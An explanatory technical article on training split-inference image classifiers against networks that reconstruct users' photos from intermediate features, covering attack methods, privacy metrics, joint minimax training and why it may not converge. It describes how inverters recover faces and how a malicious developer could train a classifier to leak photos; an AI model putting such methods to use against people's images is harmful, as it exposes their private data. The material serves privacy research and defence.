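# Training a classifier against a network that reconstructs its inputs

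## Split models, inverters and how reconstruction is measured

Adversarial training against reconstruction is a privacy defence for neural networks that run partly on a user's device and partly on a remote server. The device sends the server intermediate numbers instead of the raw photo or recording, but anyone who obtains those numbers can often use a second neural network to convert them back into something close to the original. To defend against this, the developer trains such a network to reconstruct inputs and, at the same time, trains the first layers of the main model to make it fail, while keeping the main model accurate. Most experiments with the idea date from 2019 to 2024, and attacks have improved a good deal since.

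### Split inference

Consider a phone app that reports whether the person in a face photo is smiling or wearing glasses. The full network needs too much computation for the phone, so the phone runs only the first few layers, the *encoder*, and sends their output, the *features*, to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, the *task head*, and returns the attributes. Together, the encoder and task head form the *classifier*, and the *split point* is the last layer that runs on the phone. *DeepObfuscator* (2019), an early version of the defence, addresses this smartphone case. It simulates an attacker who eavesdrops on the features to recover the raw image and infer attributes that the user would rather keep private.

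The features can hold a great deal of information about the photo that the task head never uses. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) splits ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, after the second of its four main stages. The phone's part of the network turns a colour face crop of 48 by 48 pixels, which holds 6,912 numbers, into 4,608 numbers, two-thirds as many.

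Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that people often assume a photo is protected because it stays on the phone. Encrypting the connection only protects the features sent to the server from someone intercepting the traffic. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) points out that encryption does not prevent reconstruction once the features are exposed, and an ordinary server has to decrypt the features to process them.

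### Training an inverter, or searching for the image

The usual attack needs no photo from the victim. The attacker collects face images of its own, runs each one through the encoder, and stores the image next to its features. On these pairs it trains an *inverter* $g$, a network that takes features in and puts an image out:

$$\min_g \sum_j \lVert g(E(x_j)) - x_j \rVert^2$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $x_j$ is the attacker's $j$-th image. To reconstruct a stranger's photo, the attacker passes its features through $g$ once.

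Such reconstructions tend to look soft because of the squared error. Many images can share nearly the same features, and the output that minimises the expected squared error is their average. Perera and colleagues describe the result as blurry wherever those images differ. If the features fix the outline of a face but not the way the hair falls, for example, the hair comes out blurred. Their inverter, from November 2026, adds a generative stage that fills in one plausible version of the missing detail. When it was tested on undefended features from five modern networks, the vision model CLIP classified about 80% of the recovered images the same way as the originals.

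The older alternative trains nothing. Given intercepted features $z$, the attacker starts from a nearly uniform grey image and adjusts its pixels until the encoder's output matches:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \lVert E(x') - z \rVert^2 + \beta\,\Omega(x')$$

The term $\Omega$ penalises images that look unnatural, for instance those with large jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Hoefler and colleagues ran this search for 1,500 to 2,000 steps per image. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, notes that the search suits a small number of targets, whereas a trained inverter needs data and computation up front but little computation per image afterwards. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, cite about six seconds per image for a search and five milliseconds for a trained inverter.

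The trained inverter also tends to produce better reconstructions than the search. On the full features of face photos, Hoefler and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.840 for the inverter and 0.516 for the search, where 1 means an identical image. Training on thousands of faces helps the inverter more than a hand-written rule about natural images helps the search.

### What the attacker has to know

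Searching for the image requires gradients, so the attacker needs the encoder's weights, which is called *white-box* access. The inverter needs only *black-box* access, where the attacker feeds in images and reads the resulting features without seeing the weights. Anyone who can run the app's encoder on chosen photos has black-box access, and a service provider that wrote the app also has the weights. In the *query-free* setting, the attacker cannot run the encoder at all. According to *Model Inversion Attacks*, the first systematic attacks on split inference also covered this setting, by first building an imitation of the encoder.

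An inverter's accuracy also depends on its training data. Yang and colleagues attacked a classifier of celebrity faces with inverters trained on three sets of images: photos from the classifier's own dataset, photos of other celebrities with every overlapping person removed, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The inverter trained on other celebrities still reconstructed faces accurately, but the one trained on CIFAR-10 did poorly. In a parallel test with handwritten digits, the inverter produced recognisable versions of digits it had never seen in training. The inverters worked only from the classifier's final class scores, which should be harder to invert than features from the middle of the network.

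The attacker also needs little of this data, so a defence that relies on the attacker lacking suitable photos is weak. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained a black-box inverter on about 4,000 image-feature pairs by starting from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Hoefler and colleagues used only 100 images in a harder test, where the inverter's input showed which 5% of the features were largest but not their values. Their inverter still beat the white-box search, although its pictures were poor (a structural similarity of 0.173, rising to 0.414 with 100,000 images).

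### Two meanings of "model inversion"

*Ensembler* (2024) warns that the literature uses one name for two attacks. In the attack described so far, someone intercepts the features of a particular photo and recovers that photo. In the other, the attacker takes a trained face recogniser and, without intercepting anything, looks for an image that it confidently assigns to, say, person 12, hoping for a recognisable portrait of someone in the training set. Yang and colleagues call the first attack *data reconstruction* and the second *training class inference*.

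The two attacks put different people at risk. One threatens the app's users, and the other threatens the people whose photos trained the model. Training against an inverter is a defence against data reconstruction, and "reconstruction attack" refers only to that below. Results about training classes do not necessarily apply to data reconstruction, though some are relevant to interpreting a privacy score.

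### Scores and their disagreements

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE) between the original $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, taken over all $n$ pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

An MSE of zero means the reconstruction is identical to the input, so a defender wants a high MSE. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels relative to $R$, the width of the pixel range. It falls as the error rises, so a defender wants a low PSNR.

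Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For windows with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+c_2)}$$

averaged over the image, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. It reaches 1 for identical images and can fall to −1, and lower means better protection. Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) repeats the comparison of contrast and structure on successively shrunken copies of the images and multiplies the results, which gives coarse layout more say than plain SSIM does.

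Identity-based scores measure whether a reconstructed face can still be recognized as the same person, instead of comparing pixels. Hoefler and colleagues passed each reconstruction through FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and looked for the closest match in a gallery of 211 people. The gallery used a different photo of each person from the one the attack tried to reconstruct. The rank-1 rate is the share of reconstructions whose closest match is the correct person, and random guessing would give 0.47%.

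These scores can disagree sharply. In one of their controls, Hoefler and colleagues again gave the inverter only the positions of the largest features, but shuffled them in blocks. SSIM was 0.501, which suggests a substantial leak, yet the rank-1 rate was only 1.1%. With the positions left in order, SSIM was 0.751 and the rate was 24.5%. The choice of score can even change which of two attacks ranks higher. Ren and colleagues compared a trained inverter with a search-based method on features from AlexNet, an older image classifier. The inverter had the better PSNR (18.65 against 15.45 decibels), but a separate classifier recognised the object in only 4.1% of its images, against 16.1% for the search. Perera and colleagues found that, of the variants of their own system they tried, the one with the highest PSNR did worst on every other measure they reported for the comparison.

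Human judgement is the obvious check on a reconstruction metric. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, had five annotators judge whether each reconstruction was recognisable, then ranked 14 classifiers by how much they leaked. Kendall's tau between the human ranking and the SSIM ranking was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ties aside, SSIM ordered about 65 of every 100 pairs of models as people did, compared with 50 expected by chance. The attacks in that study worked from training gradients rather than features, but the difficulty of comparing two images is the same. A low SSIM or a high MSE is weak evidence of privacy unless a measure closer to recognition agrees with it.

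### Pixel ranges and the mean-image yardstick

An MSE can't be interpreted without knowing the pixel range. Stretching the range by a factor $a$ multiplies the MSE by $a^2$, and researchers routinely rescale pixels. For example, *Tangma* (2025), a paper on an unrelated topic, rescales CIFAR-10 images from 0–255 to 0–1 and then to a range of −1 to 1, and the second step quadruples every MSE. PSNR is unaffected by rescaling as long as $R$ matches the pixel range.

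A natural baseline is the error of an attacker who ignores the features and always submits the same average image. If the features carried no information, no inverter could do better under squared error, and the error would equal the variance of the pixels. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives the standard deviations of CIFAR-10's three colour channels on the 0–1 scale as 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616. Their squares average 0.063, which is the MSE of always guessing the mean colour. Guessing the mean value of each pixel does slightly better. The mean-colour guess has an MSE of about 0.25 on the −1 to 1 scale and about 4,090 on the 0–255 scale. Its PSNR is 12 decibels on all three scales.

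So a reported MSE of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 might describe an inverter that does slightly better than guessing the mean image, or one with three times the error of that guess. Since the attacker can always fall back on the mean image, an error well above that baseline shows that this particular inverter failed. It cannot show that the features contain less information about the input than they would at an error of 0.063.

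*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) reports an average MSE of 0.0291, presumably on the 0–1 scale, between a CIFAR-10 image and its nearest neighbour among the images the attacker already holds. A reconstruction with a lower MSE is closer to its target than that nearest neighbour typically is.

SSIM needs its own baseline, which varies with the dataset. In tests by Hoefler and colleagues, the mean image scored 0.145 on varied natural images. An inverter that received no informative input scored 0.276 on their aligned faces, because centred faces resemble one another.

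### A different kind of adversarial training

"Adversarial training" usually refers to something else: making a classifier robust to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in its input. The developer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $\ell$ the classification loss and $\delta$ a perturbation no larger than $\varepsilon$. The adversary here alters the image to cause a wrong label. In the defence against reconstruction the image stays as it is, and the adversary is an inverter working from the features.

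Robustness to perturbations seems to make training-class inference easier. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) started from a grey image and changed it to raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's score for one class. A normally trained network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, though it looked like nothing in particular. With a perturbation-robust network of the same architecture, the process took 1,136 steps and the result looked like a bird. The average distance to the nearest training image was 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 for the normally trained one. This comparison is rough because each network's own features were used to find the nearest training image.

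Later work turned the observation into a general trade-off between privacy and robustness. Torp, Smith and Breuer found in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) that three defences against training-class inference leaked less as they became more fragile to small perturbations. Smith, Torp and Breuer extended the test to 13 training methods in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026). On celebrity faces, the usual scoring network made two perturbation-robust models seem to leak less than an undefended one, recognising the target in 67.6% and 43.0% of their reconstructions, against 82.3%. A perturbation-robust scoring network reversed this comparison on the same images, recognising the target in 93.4% and 90.1%, against 46.3%.

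Neither scorer is definitive, and a third measure, distance in FaceNet's representation, ranked one robust model above the undefended one and the other below it. A model that the researchers deliberately trained to be fragile provides better support for the trade-off. It classified faces almost as accurately as the undefended model (94.1% against 94.3%), but the usual scorer recognised only 5.8% of its reconstructions. All of these attacks targeted training classes, so it is still unclear how far the trade-off extends to the features of a single user's photo.

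## How the classifier and the inverter are trained together

The defence trains a simulated inverter in parallel with the classifier and adds one term to the ordinary classification objective. This term lowers the classifier's loss when the inverter reconstructs the input badly.

### The objective

The encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ with label $y$ into features $z = E(x)$, which go to both the task head $h$ and the simulated inverter $g$. The developer tries to solve

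$$\min_{E,h}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(h(E(x)),\,y\big)-\lambda\,R\big(x,\,g(E(x))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $R$ is the reconstruction error, for example the MSE. The privacy weight $\lambda$ is zero or positive. The inverter appears only in the term with the minus sign, so maximising over $g$ makes the reconstruction error as small as possible. An equivalent way to write the problem is

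$$\min_{E,h}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(h(E(x)),\,y\big)-\lambda\,\min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\,R\big(x,\,g(E(x))\big)\Big\}$$

The encoder should do well against the best possible inverter for its own features. Nobody can find that inverter exactly for deep networks, so the developer trains one to approximate it.

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. At the other extreme, an encoder trained only for privacy can achieve it perfectly by producing the same output for every image, as Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018) point out in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*. The classification loss prevents this because the task head needs features that differ between classes, for example between smiling and unsmiling faces.

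The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of $R$, so the same privacy weight can have a much stronger effect in one paper than in another. With the MSE as $R$, rescaling pixels from a 0–1 range to a range of −1 to 1 has the same effect on the encoder as quadrupling $\lambda$. Summing the squared errors over the image instead of averaging them is equivalent to multiplying $\lambda$ by the number of pixel values in the image.

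### One iteration

In practice, training alternates between the two networks. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations* (Xiao, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". It assigns 160,000 images to a private set, which represents the service provider's training data, and 40,000 to a public set, which represents similar photos that an attacker could collect.

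To update the inverter, the developer runs a batch of public images through the encoder and trains the inverter to recover them from the features, keeping the encoder and task head fixed. This is the same as the black-box attack on a finished encoder, except that the developer updates the encoder in response after each inverter step.

On the encoder's turn, the developer runs a batch of labelled private images through the encoder and passes the features to both the task head and the inverter. The loss is the classification loss minus $\lambda$ times the reconstruction error, and it updates the encoder and task head. The inverter's weights stay fixed, but the gradient still passes through the inverter on its way to the encoder's weights $\theta_E$:

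$$\nabla_{\theta_E}\big(-\lambda R\big)=-\lambda\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_E}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat{x}}R$$

The middle factor measures how the reconstruction $\hat{x} = g(z)$ responds to a small change in each feature, so it shows which feature changes would worsen the reconstruction most. If this step also updated the inverter, the inverter would get worse at reconstructing inputs, and the loss would fall without the encoder removing any information about the input from its features.

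The inverter and the encoder use separate sets of training photos, so the encoder trains against the inverter's performance on photos the inverter has not learned from. A real attacker faces the same task when reconstructing a stranger's photo from its features. Training does not use photos of the app's eventual users. After training, the developer discards the simulated inverter and ships the encoder.

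In the main experiments of Xiao and colleagues, the encoder is an entire ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and its last layer outputs 1,000 features. Two further layers form the task head. The inverter roughly reverses the encoder, expanding the 1,000 features in stages into a colour image. A phone that could not run all of ResNet-50 would need an earlier split point, and the team also tested five earlier points.

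### Where the method came from

The alternating scheme comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014). A generator turns random numbers into images, a discriminator estimates whether an image is real, and each trains against the other. Ideally the discriminator would reach its optimum before every generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation and would likely cause overfitting on a finite dataset. They instead trained the discriminator for $k$ steps per generator step, with $k = 1$ in their experiments. The discriminator then stays close to its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. Privacy training likewise assumes that the inverter stays close to its optimum if the classifier changes slowly enough.

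An encoder trained for privacy, however, has to withstand attackers who start training after its weights are final. People who train a GAN usually want the generator's images, so it does them no harm if the discriminator could have improved with more training. Pittaluga and colleagues tested their own method against such attackers, having trained an encoder against a classifier for a private attribute. In one experiment, the encoder had to hide whether a picture showed an army base while preserving whether it showed an airport terminal. With standard GAN updates, the private classifier did badly during joint training but recovered much of its accuracy once the encoder was frozen.

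Part of the trouble was the loss. If the encoder maximises the classifier's error, the classifier tends to become confidently wrong, and it can then recover by swapping its two answers. Pittaluga and colleagues instead trained the encoder towards the opposite of the classifier's current prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct, which pushes the classifier towards uncertainty. The same problem arises with reconstructions, but this fix is for yes-or-no attributes, and a picture has no single opposite to aim for.

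Training against an attribute classifier requires labels for everything the user might want to hide. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018) includes a defence that doesn't need these labels. A second network was trained to reconstruct the original text, character by character, from a text classifier's features, and the classifier was trained to minimise its own loss minus a multiple of the second network's loss. Because the second network is trained to recover the whole text, nobody has to decide in advance which parts are private.

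Liu, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Adversarial Network*, combined the two kinds of adversary and applied them to images, sound and motion-sensor data. Their encoder minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda_2\,\lVert x-g(z)\rVert^2-\lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{private}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{private}}$ is the error of a network that guesses a private attribute, such as who is driving a car. Four of their six tasks had no private attribute, which left the inverter as the only adversary. In each round, the algorithm repeats a block of ordinary updates $k$ times: the encoder and task head train for accuracy, and both adversaries train to attack. One update on the combined loss follows. Every step in a round uses the same batch of data, so the encoder trains against an inverter that has just practised on the very images in question. This is a harder opponent than the one Xiao and colleagues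 simulated with separate sets, but a less realistic one.

### What each reconstruction loss rewards

The choice of $R$ determines what counts as a bad reconstruction. Liu, Du and colleagues used squared pixel error, which is simple but has an odd optimum. Suppose the encoder learns features that make the fixed inverter output a photographic negative of each input. For CIFAR-10 images with pixels from 0 to 1, a negative has an MSE of at least 0.25, four times the error of guessing the mean colour, yet anyone can turn it back into the original. The inverter can learn to undo the negative on its next turn, and the encoder then has to change its features again. This cycle can keep the training from settling.

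Pixel error also does not account for what makes a face recognisable. *DeepObfuscator* replaced its own loss with the pixel loss from the Privacy Adversarial Network and left the rest of its training procedure unchanged. Some pixels around the face changed a great deal, but the person remained easy to identify. The evidence is a few example pictures chosen by the developers of the competing loss.

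A *perceptual loss* compares what a pretrained network extracts from the two images. Xiao and colleagues used the activations $\phi$ of VGG, an image classifier trained on a large collection of everyday pictures, at five depths:

$$R(x,\hat{x})=\lambda_1\,\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\lVert \phi(\hat{x})-\phi(x)\rVert^2$$

These two weights replace the single $\lambda$. Slightly changing the brightness of the whole image adds to the pixel error but should barely affect the edges, textures and parts that VGG responds to. The perceptual term therefore rewards the encoder more for disrupting the structure of the face. It also makes the trade-off clear, since at the highest weight tested the reconstructions resembled an average face and the attribute predictions were no better than chance.

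The inverter can also use a GAN loss, which rewards it for output that a discriminator classifies as a real photo. The encoder has no corresponding term and doesn't need one, because a blurry picture of the right person reveals more than a realistic picture of someone else.

Structural similarity offers a third measure of failure. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Split to Share*, divide the features among three servers, on the assumption that the servers do not cooperate, and train a separate inverter on each share. Their encoder minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times

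$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\hat{x}_i)-\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}_i)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of shares and $\hat{x}_i$ the reconstruction from share $i$. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the SSIM part will usually dominate, because it can vary by a whole unit while the MSE of a poor reconstruction is often around 0.1. SSIM does not solve the problem of the negative. Inverting an image makes its covariance with the original negative, which pushes SSIM below zero, so a perfectly reversible picture again earns the encoder a better score than a uniform grey one.

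*DeepObfuscator* gives the encoder something to aim for as well as something to avoid. Its loss uses multi-scale SSIM and an image of random Gaussian noise, $n$. The encoder minimises the task loss plus

$$\lambda\Big[\big(1-\text{MS-SSIM}(n,\hat{x})\big)-\big(1-\text{MS-SSIM}(x,\hat{x})\big)\Big]=\lambda\Big[\text{MS-SSIM}(x,\hat{x})-\text{MS-SSIM}(n,\hat{x})\Big]$$

The loss favors reconstructions that resemble the noise and differ from the photo. A negative of the photo keeps the outlines of the face and does not resemble noise, so this loss rewards it less than plain SSIM would. But the loss only measures the current inverter's output. Features that make this inverter output noise may still contain the face in a form that another inverter could recover. MS-SSIM is also one of the paper's main privacy scores, so the encoder is trained on a measure later used to evaluate it.

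### The training loop in *DeepObfuscator*

*DeepObfuscator* splits VGG16, a 16-layer version of VGG, after its first four convolutional layers. The simulated inverter mirrors those layers, on the assumption that an attacker who knew the encoder's design would build the same inverter. A second adversary, with the same architecture as the task head, predicts private attributes such as gender.

This second adversary was added because neither kind of protection provided the other. When the encoder was trained only against the inverter, the reconstructions lost almost all visible detail, but gender could still be detected in them with 93.7% accuracy. When it was trained only to hide gender, the reconstructions still showed who the person was. The drawback is that the developer again needs labels for each private attribute.

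Training starts with a warm-up. The encoder and task head first learn the task with no privacy term, and then the two adversaries learn to attack the resulting features. Without this step, the encoder's first privacy updates would come from an inverter that could not yet reconstruct anything, and its gradients would carry little information about which features matter. After the warm-up, the loop works through the training data four batches at a time:

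| Batch | Loss to minimise | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task loss plus the weighted similarity term above | Encoder |
| 2 | Task loss minus the weighted error of the attribute adversary | Encoder |
| 3 | Reconstruction error, and separately the attribute error | Inverter and attribute adversary |
| 4 | Task loss | Task head |

The fourth batch lets the task head adapt to features that changed during the first two batches. Xiao and colleagues update the encoder and task head together, so they have no separate step for this.

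Two details of the loop probably favour the encoder. First, it gets two updates for each one the inverter gets, whereas the GAN procedure gives the adversary at least as many updates as its opponent. With 160,000 training images in batches of 64, an epoch contains 2,500 batches, and the inverter trains on only 625 of them. Second, the loss in the second batch rewards the encoder when the attribute adversary is confidently wrong, a weakness that Pittaluga and colleagues had identified a year earlier. Low adversary accuracy during training is therefore a poor guide to how well a new classifier could learn to predict the attribute from the same features.

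### Diffusion models as the simulated inverter

Early simulated inverters were small networks that the developer trained from scratch. More recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise and represent in detail what natural images look like. Liu, Wen and colleagues keep the alternating scheme. They start with a trained classifier, train one diffusion model per share to reconstruct the input, freeze these models while the classifier trains against them, and repeat.

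Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, train without alternating between the classifier and the inverter. They leave the vision model CLIP unchanged and insert a small network $P(z) = z + f(z)$ between it and the task head. The last layer of $f$ starts at zero, so $P$ initially leaves the features unchanged. The simulated inverter is IP-Adapter, a public add-on that lets the image generator Stable Diffusion work from CLIP features. It is already trained on ordinary CLIP features, and its weights stay fixed while $P$ and the task head train. $R$ is a weighted mix of pixel error and LPIPS, a standard perceptual distance.

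Athanasiou and colleagues chose a fixed inverter to avoid the instability of alternating updates. This removes the inner minimum from the objective, so $P$ only has to make one inverter fail. It could do so without removing any information, by moving the features into a format that inverter wasn't trained on. The authors therefore train a new copy of the attack on the protected features afterwards, and the case for the method depends on that second test.

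The task head has to train at the same time as $P$. If $P$ trained for privacy first and the task head came later, no training signal would show which information $P$ should keep, and $P$ would damage useful and revealing features alike.

### Perturbing the output at release

Some defences train a simulated inverter but leave the classifier unchanged. They use the inverter's gradient to compute a small perturbation each time the system releases or stores something. This resembles the adversarial perturbation of images, with the inverter as the network under attack.

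Wen, Yiu and Hui, in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples* (2021), protect the class scores that a classifier returns, rather than features from the middle of the network. For scores $y$ they look for a perturbation $e$ that solves

$$\max_{e}\;R\big(x,\,g(y+e)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert e\rVert\le\varepsilon,\quad \arg\max(y+e)=\arg\max y$$

The first constraint limits the distortion and the second preserves the predicted label. In each of ten steps, the algorithm moves the scores in the direction that increases the inverter's error. It then raises the predicted class's score back to the top if another class has overtaken it, and shrinks the total change if that change exceeds $\varepsilon$. The predicted label never changes, so accuracy can't fall. On face photos, the method increased the reconstruction error almost twentyfold against an attacking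 inverter with two more hidden layers than the simulated one. Wen and colleagues report that the method also remained effective when the attacker knew about the defence and trained to counter it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-preserving Adversarial Facial Features*, address a different leak. A face-recognition server stores the features of its registered users, and a thief copies the database. Their method, AdvFace, perturbs the features before storage. The server has no original photo against which to measure the inverter's error, so it makes a substitute:

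1. It reconstructs a face from the submitted features with its own inverter.
2. It runs that face through the encoder to obtain a new set of features.
3. It perturbs the new features, within a fixed bound, so that the inverter can no longer recover the substitute face, and stores the result.

AdvFace does not require retraining the recognition network, which matters to a company that has already installed that network on millions of devices. But AdvFace assumes the server is honest. The phone still sends the original features, so the method does not protect against an eavesdropper on the connection or a curious provider.

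Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial training ruins face recognition, citing a fall in accuracy from 99.97% to 30.38% on a driver-identification task. Those figures match an experiment in *DeepObfuscator* in which the encoder was supposed to hide the driver's identity. Accuracy on the intended task, recognising what the driver was doing, fell only from 98.32% to 95.49%. The worry is still reasonable for face recognition, because the details that the task head needs overlap heavily with those that make a reconstruction recognisable, so the two terms of the objective conflict more.

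### The same term with the opposite sign

A developer can also use joint training to make inversion easier. Yang and colleagues consider a malicious developer who distributes a classifier and later hopes to reconstruct users' photos from the scores it produces. This developer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(F(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,R\big(x,\,g(F(x))\big)\Big]$$

over both the classifier $F$ and the inverter $g$. With a plus sign there is no contest between the networks. Both benefit from a low reconstruction error, and the classifier learns to pack extra information about the photo into its scores.

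On face photos, joint training reduced the average reconstruction loss from 0.1072 to 0.0085, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.8%. On handwritten digits, the loss fell from 0.3120 to 0.0197 and accuracy from 99.4% to 99.2%. A user who looked only at accuracy would be unlikely to notice that the classifier had been trained with an inverter.

However, the malicious developer may not need to change the classifier. Yang and colleagues also left the face classifier unchanged and trained a black-box inverter on the original training photos plus a large set of photos of other celebrities. Its reconstruction loss was 0.0083, slightly lower than with joint training, and the classifier kept its full accuracy. The ordinary classifier's scores already contained enough information for a reconstruction of that quality, but the first inverter had lacked the training data to extract it.

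## Why the training may fail to converge

The objective measures the encoder against the best possible inverter for its current features, but in practice the encoder is trained against whatever inverter the last few gradient steps have produced. Xiao and colleagues alternate updates to the two networks "until convergence". If the networks settle at a point where neither can improve, the trained inverter may be a fair substitute for the best one. Otherwise, a high reconstruction error may only mean that the inverter has not caught up with the encoder's latest changes.

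*Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (Wu, Wang et al., 2019) explains that the training is not guaranteed to converge because alternating gradient steps reliably solve a minimax problem only if it is convex for one side and concave for the other, and deep networks don't meet this condition. The training also involves three networks instead of the usual two, since the task head cooperates with the encoder while the adversary works against it. TrustCLIP (2026) keeps its simulated inverter fixed to avoid this instability.

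### An example with two numbers

Let the input be two independent standard normal numbers, $s$ and $n$, and let the label be the sign of $s$. The task needs only $s$, so $n$ plays the part of the private detail in a photo. The encoder sends $s$ unchanged, together with a second feature $z = bn + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $v$. The encoder controls $b$. The inverter reads $s$ directly and estimates $n$ as $az$, which gives it a mean squared error on $n$ of

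$$(1-ab)^2 + a^2v$$

For a given $b$, the best choice is $a = b/(b^2+v)$, which gives an error of $v/(b^2+v)$. No other form of inverter can do better, because all the variables are Gaussian. An inverter that ignores $z$ and guesses the mean has an error of 1.

Suppose there is no noise and the developer fits the inverter at $b=1$, which gives $a=1$, and then freezes it. The second column of the table shows the frozen inverter's error as the encoder changes $b$. The other two columns show what an inverter retrained at each value of $b$ would achieve.

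| $b$ | Frozen inverter, no noise | Retrained inverter, no noise | Retrained inverter, $v=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.01 |

Against the frozen inverter, the encoder gains four times as much by flipping the sign of $n$ as by erasing it. But the flip gives no protection, because a retrained inverter reverses it. Shrinking $n$ to a tenth of its size also works well against the frozen inverter, but a retrained one learns to multiply by ten. Without noise, only erasing $n$ completely ($b=0$) protects it from a retrained inverter.

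Training the inverter to perfection before every encoder step does not solve this. The encoder's gradient comes from the derivative of the squared error with respect to $b$, which without noise is $-2a(1-ab)$. A perfect inverter has $ab=1$, so this derivative is zero. The encoder then gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, even though the input can be recovered exactly from its features.

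Noise removes this flat region. With $v=0.01$, the best inverter's error rises smoothly from about 0.01 at $b=1$ to 1 at $b=0$, and the encoder can follow the slope. But the slope's size is only about 0.02 at $b=1$, compared with about 5 at $b=0.1$. The privacy term therefore has little effect on the encoder while the features still reveal $n$ clearly, and training may need a large privacy weight or a lot of time to get past that stage.

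### Cycling and stalling

Gradient training of both sides does not find $b=0$ in the noiseless version either. Suppose the inverter and the encoder move at the same time, at the same rate, in very small steps. The inverter reduces the error and the encoder raises it:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2a(1-ab)$$

If we multiply the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$, their sum is zero, so $a^2+b^2$ is constant and $(a,b)$ moves on a circle. Starting from an untrained inverter, with $a=0$ and $b=1$, the pair circles forever. The encoder shrinks $n$ until $b=0$, then brings it back with the opposite sign as the inverter adjusts. The developer would therefore find $n$ erased only if training stopped as $b$ passed through zero.

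When training starts from $a=0$ and $b=1.5$, the circle is large enough to meet the curve $ab=1$. Training converges there, at about $a=0.78$ and $b=1.28$, but the reconstruction at that point is perfect.

With a faster inverter, training stalls instead of cycling. If the inverter learns 100 times as fast as the encoder, the run that starts at $a=0$ and $b=1$ stops at about $b=0.995$, with the encoder barely changed and the reconstruction again perfect.

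With noise, $a^2+b^2$ shrinks at the rate $4va^2$, and the pair spirals in to $a=b=0$, where the encoder has erased $n$ and the inverter guesses the mean. The spiral is slow, with each loop near the centre shrinking its radius by about 3% at $v=0.01$. In practice, training takes finite steps, and if the encoder and inverter step simultaneously, each step also pushes the pair slightly outwards. Near the centre, this push outweighs the damping once the step size exceeds $v/2$, or 0.005 here. Alternating their steps avoids this particular problem.

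The jump at $b=0$ in the noiseless case also occurs with other linear encoders. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, studied encoders that hide a chosen attribute, such as gender. They proved that the objective is neither convex nor differentiable even when the encoder, the task head and the adversary are all linear. The best linear adversary's error depends only on which directions of the input the encoder keeps, not on how strongly it transmits them. Applied to reconstruction, their formula shows that if the input has $d$ uncorrelated directions of variance 1 and a linear encoder keeps $r$ of them, the best linear inverter's total squared error is $d-r$. The error therefore stays the same while the encoder weakens a direction, then jumps by 1 when the encoder removes it.

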